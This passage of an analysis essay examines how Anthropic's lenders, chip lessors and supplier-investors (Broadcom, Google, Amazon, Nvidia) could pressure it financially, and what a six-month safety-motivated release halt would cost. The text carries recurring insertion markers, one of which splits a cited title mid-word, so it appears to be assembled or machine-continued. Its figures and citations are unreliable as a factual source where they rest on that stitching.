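Bondholders and banks get no vote and no share of the profits, so they rely on covenants, such as the minimum amount of cash that MPower had to hold. Large, profitable companies can often borrow with few covenants, while weaker borrowers have to accept stricter ones. At the end of September, Anthropic had $14.8 billion of unused credit.

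Lenders have the most power when a company cannot pay its debts. An American bankruptcy court can approve a plan that cancels the old shares and gives new ones to creditors, so every share structure depends on the company staying solvent. Anthropic is nowhere near bankruptcy, but if it went bankrupt, the canceled shares could include the ones that let its trust elect directors and its founders control other votes.

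### Leases and the lenders behind them

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so other companies borrow the money to build it. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic's promise to pay rent lets the owners finance the buildings and chips.

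In a $63 billion deal in October, for example, a company created for the purpose will buy chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the loans with the first claim on the assets, and the investment firm Blackstone is supplying committed financing with the second claim. Broadcom has agreed to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the first-claim loans, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

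None of these lenders needs a seat on Anthropic's board, because if Anthropic stopped paying rent, they could try to recover their money from the chips. Broadcom would have to help cover any fall in the chips' value, so it has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's chips. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." After three years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to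 lease its AI chips* that Anthropic told investors the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Google has the clearest way to pressure Anthropic without a vote. In March 2026 it agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing through 2030, and it can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has always beaten the targets, but it blacked them out of the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how far revenue would have to fall before Google could defer money. The financing available shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its right to buy stock in the listing.

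If Anthropic held back a profitable model and missed a target, Google could wait to send the money without objecting to the decision or even knowing the reason for it. The delay would hurt Anthropic only if it needed the money, as it might after a sharp fall in revenue.

Amazon's further financing of up to $15 billion becomes available to Anthropic $5 billion at a time, as the two companies reach agreed milestones for computing capacity rather than revenue. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding on Amazon's computers, though a delay in releasing a finished model would not necessarily affect the financing.

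Microsoft's power over OpenAI comes largely from its rights to OpenAI's technology. Fortune reported that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, and rights to its confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the company's releases, but a halt might achieve less because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, could still build products with the technology it is entitled to use.

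Most of the industry wants Nvidia's chips, so when they are scarce, Nvidia can decide which customers to supply first. Nvidia also owns Anthropic stock, and the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by also using chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. The terms between Anthropic and Nvidia are largely undisclosed. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that, as of mid-November, Nvidia had not named Anthropic in any of its 2026 filings.

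Most of these suppliers compete with the companies they supply. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's business from its orders, according to Forlini. There is no public evidence that any of them has used its contracts to oppose a safety decision at Anthropic, but Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that they have had little reason to complain so far.

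The suppliers also have a lot to lose from a dispute. The $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for Oracle comes entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the cloud business that Amazon's customers have contracted for but not yet received. If either AI company fell behind on its payments, its suppliers would probably rather renegotiate than lose the customer, and would ask for something in return.

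### What a six-month halt would cost

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to slow down. In November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Suppose it responded by pausing new releases for six months while still selling its existing models.

Its existing commitments would cost about $35 billion over that time, half of the $70.7 billion due in the first year. Its other expenses, excluding compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. At that rate they would add $11 billion, for a total of almost $47 billion. The table shows how much Anthropic would have to take from its $249 billion.

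| Revenue during the halt | Six months' revenue | Shortfall | Part of its cash and investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $33.9 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Falls by a quarter | $25.4 billion | $21 billion | 9% |
| Falls by half | $17.0 billion | $30 billion | 12% |
| Stops completely | $0 | $47 billion | 19% |

Anthropic could therefore pay its bills through a six-month halt even if every customer left. The estimate assumes payments are spread evenly over the year. They will probably rise as suppliers deliver more capacity, so a halt later in the year would use more money.

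Anthropic would owe most of that $47 billion even without a halt, so the cost of the halt is the revenue that Anthropic would lose. Keeping revenue flat for two quarters would cost about $11 billion if it would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, and about $27 billion if it would have kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%.

Many of Anthropic's contracts also let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice, and about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Customers would have more reason to cut back or quit if competitors kept releasing better models. Anthropic has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make a halt easier to survive.

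The greater danger comes after the halt. If Anthropic's revenue never grew again and its other expenses stayed the same, its money would run out around late 2030, or sooner if it also bought the extra capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Ending the SpaceX contracts would make the money last longer but leave Anthropic with less compute to sell. Managers who expect lost customers to stay away will expect a six-month halt to cost much more than it appears to in the table. Investors and lenders who expect the same could start pressing them long before the money runs out.

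OpenAI has not published the figures that would allow the same calculation.

### Reasons to think the pressure is weaker

A company with as much cash as Anthropic can turn down a lender's terms and wait for better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it decided how much compute to buy by assuming slow growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expected. If it still plans this way, it should be able to meet its commitments in most circumstances. But he said this before Anthropic signed its large 2026 contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and the company has since told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

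Investors have also been willing to provide money without getting control, as they did when Anthropic and Meta sold stock. While demand for shares is this high, founders can choose the investors who ask for the least.

Progress may also depend less on compute than the size of the contracts suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms and wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders assumed. If he is right, a company that lost some of its compute could stay closer to its competitors than the spending figures imply, and so could refuse a supplier's demands.

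However, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. Anthropic also needs compute to run its models for customers, no matter how cheaply it trained them. It paid extra for $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter, even though that contributed to an operating loss, which suggests that it didn't think it could do without the compute.

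### When money becomes scarce

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5. Reuters linked the selling partly to doubts about financing and returns on AI spending. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the main American indexes reached seven-month lows.

Anthropic raised its money despite a few bad weeks in the stock market, and its shares closed their first day at just over $97, about 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). So investors' worries about AI in general did not make them demand more control over one of its leading companies. That is encouraging for founders, but it was a mild test, because the downturn was short and Anthropic was growing quickly, had no urgent need for cash, and was offering shares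 that many investors had waited years to buy.

A longer fall in share prices would affect some structures more than others. At $83 a share, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by issuing about 3% more shares. At a quarter of that price, it would need to issue 13% more. Its founders would keep 50.1% of the general vote either way. Zuckerberg's share of the vote would shrink faster if Meta had to sell voting stock at a low price, which gives him another reason to want nonvoting shares.

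But a company that can't sell stock at a reasonable price has to ask its lenders and suppliers for help, and several of its sources of money could fail at the same time. If customers cut their spending on AI, Anthropic's revenue would fall while its minimum payments stayed the same. Its stock would also become harder to sell, and Google could defer its financing. Falling share prices at chipmakers and cloud companies would leave them less able to invest in their customers.

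New lenders could then ask for much more than interest, such as a veto over new debt, faster product releases or first claim on the company's technology. SoftBank got OpenAI to restructure by setting a deadline for its money, and lenders took most of MPower when it ran low on cash. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could vote against such terms, but they would need another way to pay for the compute.
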